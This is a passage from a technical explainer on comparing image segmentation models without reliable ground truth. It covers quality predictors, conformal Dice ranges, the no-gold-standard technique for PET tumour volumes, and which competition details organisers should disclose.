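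They prove that a perfect quality predictor could be turned into a perfect segmentation model. Comparing its scores for two masks that differ in one pixel would show which label is right, and repeating this for every pixel would produce the true mask. To rank two close models reliably, the predictor must therefore be more accurate on the disputed boundary than at least one of them. It was trained on public masks, so using it assumes that the models under test haven't learned the annotators' habits in those masks, which is probably false if they were trained on the same public datasets.

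The automatic judge that Cao and colleagues used for aerial images was checked against experts and agreed with them 81% of the time. If its errors were random, they would only shrink the gap between models, so a model that deserved to win 60% of comparisons would win about 56%. If the errors favoured one model, they could reverse the order, so agreement should be reported separately for the pairs that each model won.

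Some methods use the segmentation model's own uncertainty. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) computes a confidence score and checks how well it correlates with Dice. This assumes that a model is unsure where it is wrong, so a model that confidently includes every shadow would get a high score.

*Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) predicts a range for the Dice score instead of a single value, and *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) does the same for reverse classification accuracy. Both use a conformal method, which measures the prediction errors on images with trusted masks, then makes the ranges wide enough to contain, say, 90% of the real scores. This guarantee holds on average over new images of the same kind. The ranges are for Dice scores against masks like the trusted ones, so if those masks mistakenly include shadows, the ranges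 describe agreement with masks that share that error.

#### The no-gold-standard technique for PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and tumours often appear as bright areas with blurred edges. Researchers have developed a technique to compare PET segmentation methods when nobody knows the true outline. It uses a measured quantity, such as the volume of the tumour, instead of the masks themselves. For each method, it assumes that

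measured volume = slope × true volume + offset + noise

The technique assumes that each method has its own slope, offset and typical noise size, which are the same for all patients. It also assumes a general shape for the distribution of true volumes. It then finds the parameter values that make all the methods' measurements most probable, and ranks the methods by noise size divided by slope.

The basic technique assumes that the noise of different methods is independent. If two methods overestimate the same patients' tumours because they trained on the same data, their errors agree, and both look more precise than they are. The same mistake made A look better than C in the covariance calculation. Later versions also estimate how strongly the methods' noise is correlated, which adds unknowns.

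The ranking ignores the offset because a constant error is easy to subtract once known. If Y always added four pixels, it would tie with X. The technique also can't detect a misplaced mask, because it uses only the mask's volume. It suits studies that need tumour volumes and have many patients, but it can't replace an audit when the outline matters.

### What to disclose

Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 details that describe a competition and checked how often the organisers of 549 tasks had published each one. Several of the details that matter most when annotations are imperfect were among the least reported.

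| Detail | Share of tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| Who annotated the test images | 78% |
| Number of test images | 77% |
| How the ranking was computed | 36% |
| Instructions to the annotators of the test images | 34% |
| How the organisers combined several annotations | 34% |
| Possible sources of error in the reference | 28% |
| Treatment of missing results | 18% |
| Rules on additional training data | 16% |
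| Treatment of uncertainty | 7% |
| Statistical tests | 6% |

An evaluation with several imperfect annotations should report everything in this table, and also the following:

- the provenance table, including any draft masks and any training data that a model shares with a source
- each model's score against each source, as well as the combined score
- the settings that can change the reference, such as the voting threshold, the rule for ties and STAPLE's prior
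- the share of marked pixels on which the sources disagree
- the ranking with related sources counted once, and how often the winner stayed first when whole images were resampled
- how the evaluator chose the audited images, who judged them, what that person saw, and how often the answer was "can't tell"

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend publishing the full design before a competition starts. This is especially useful with imperfect annotations, because they can be combined in many defensible ways and a developer could pick the one that favours their own model. Publishing the main analysis in advance and presenting the others as checks removes that temptation. Organisers supply such details when a conference requires them. When MICCAI made 40 of the 53 details a standard part of competition proposals for 2018, the median proposal included all 40.

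If the checks disagree and there has been no audit, the models should share a rank in the results table. For X and Y, the table could also show that Y leads against A and B, which share a draft, that X leads against C, and that the models differ only on pixels 21 to 24.
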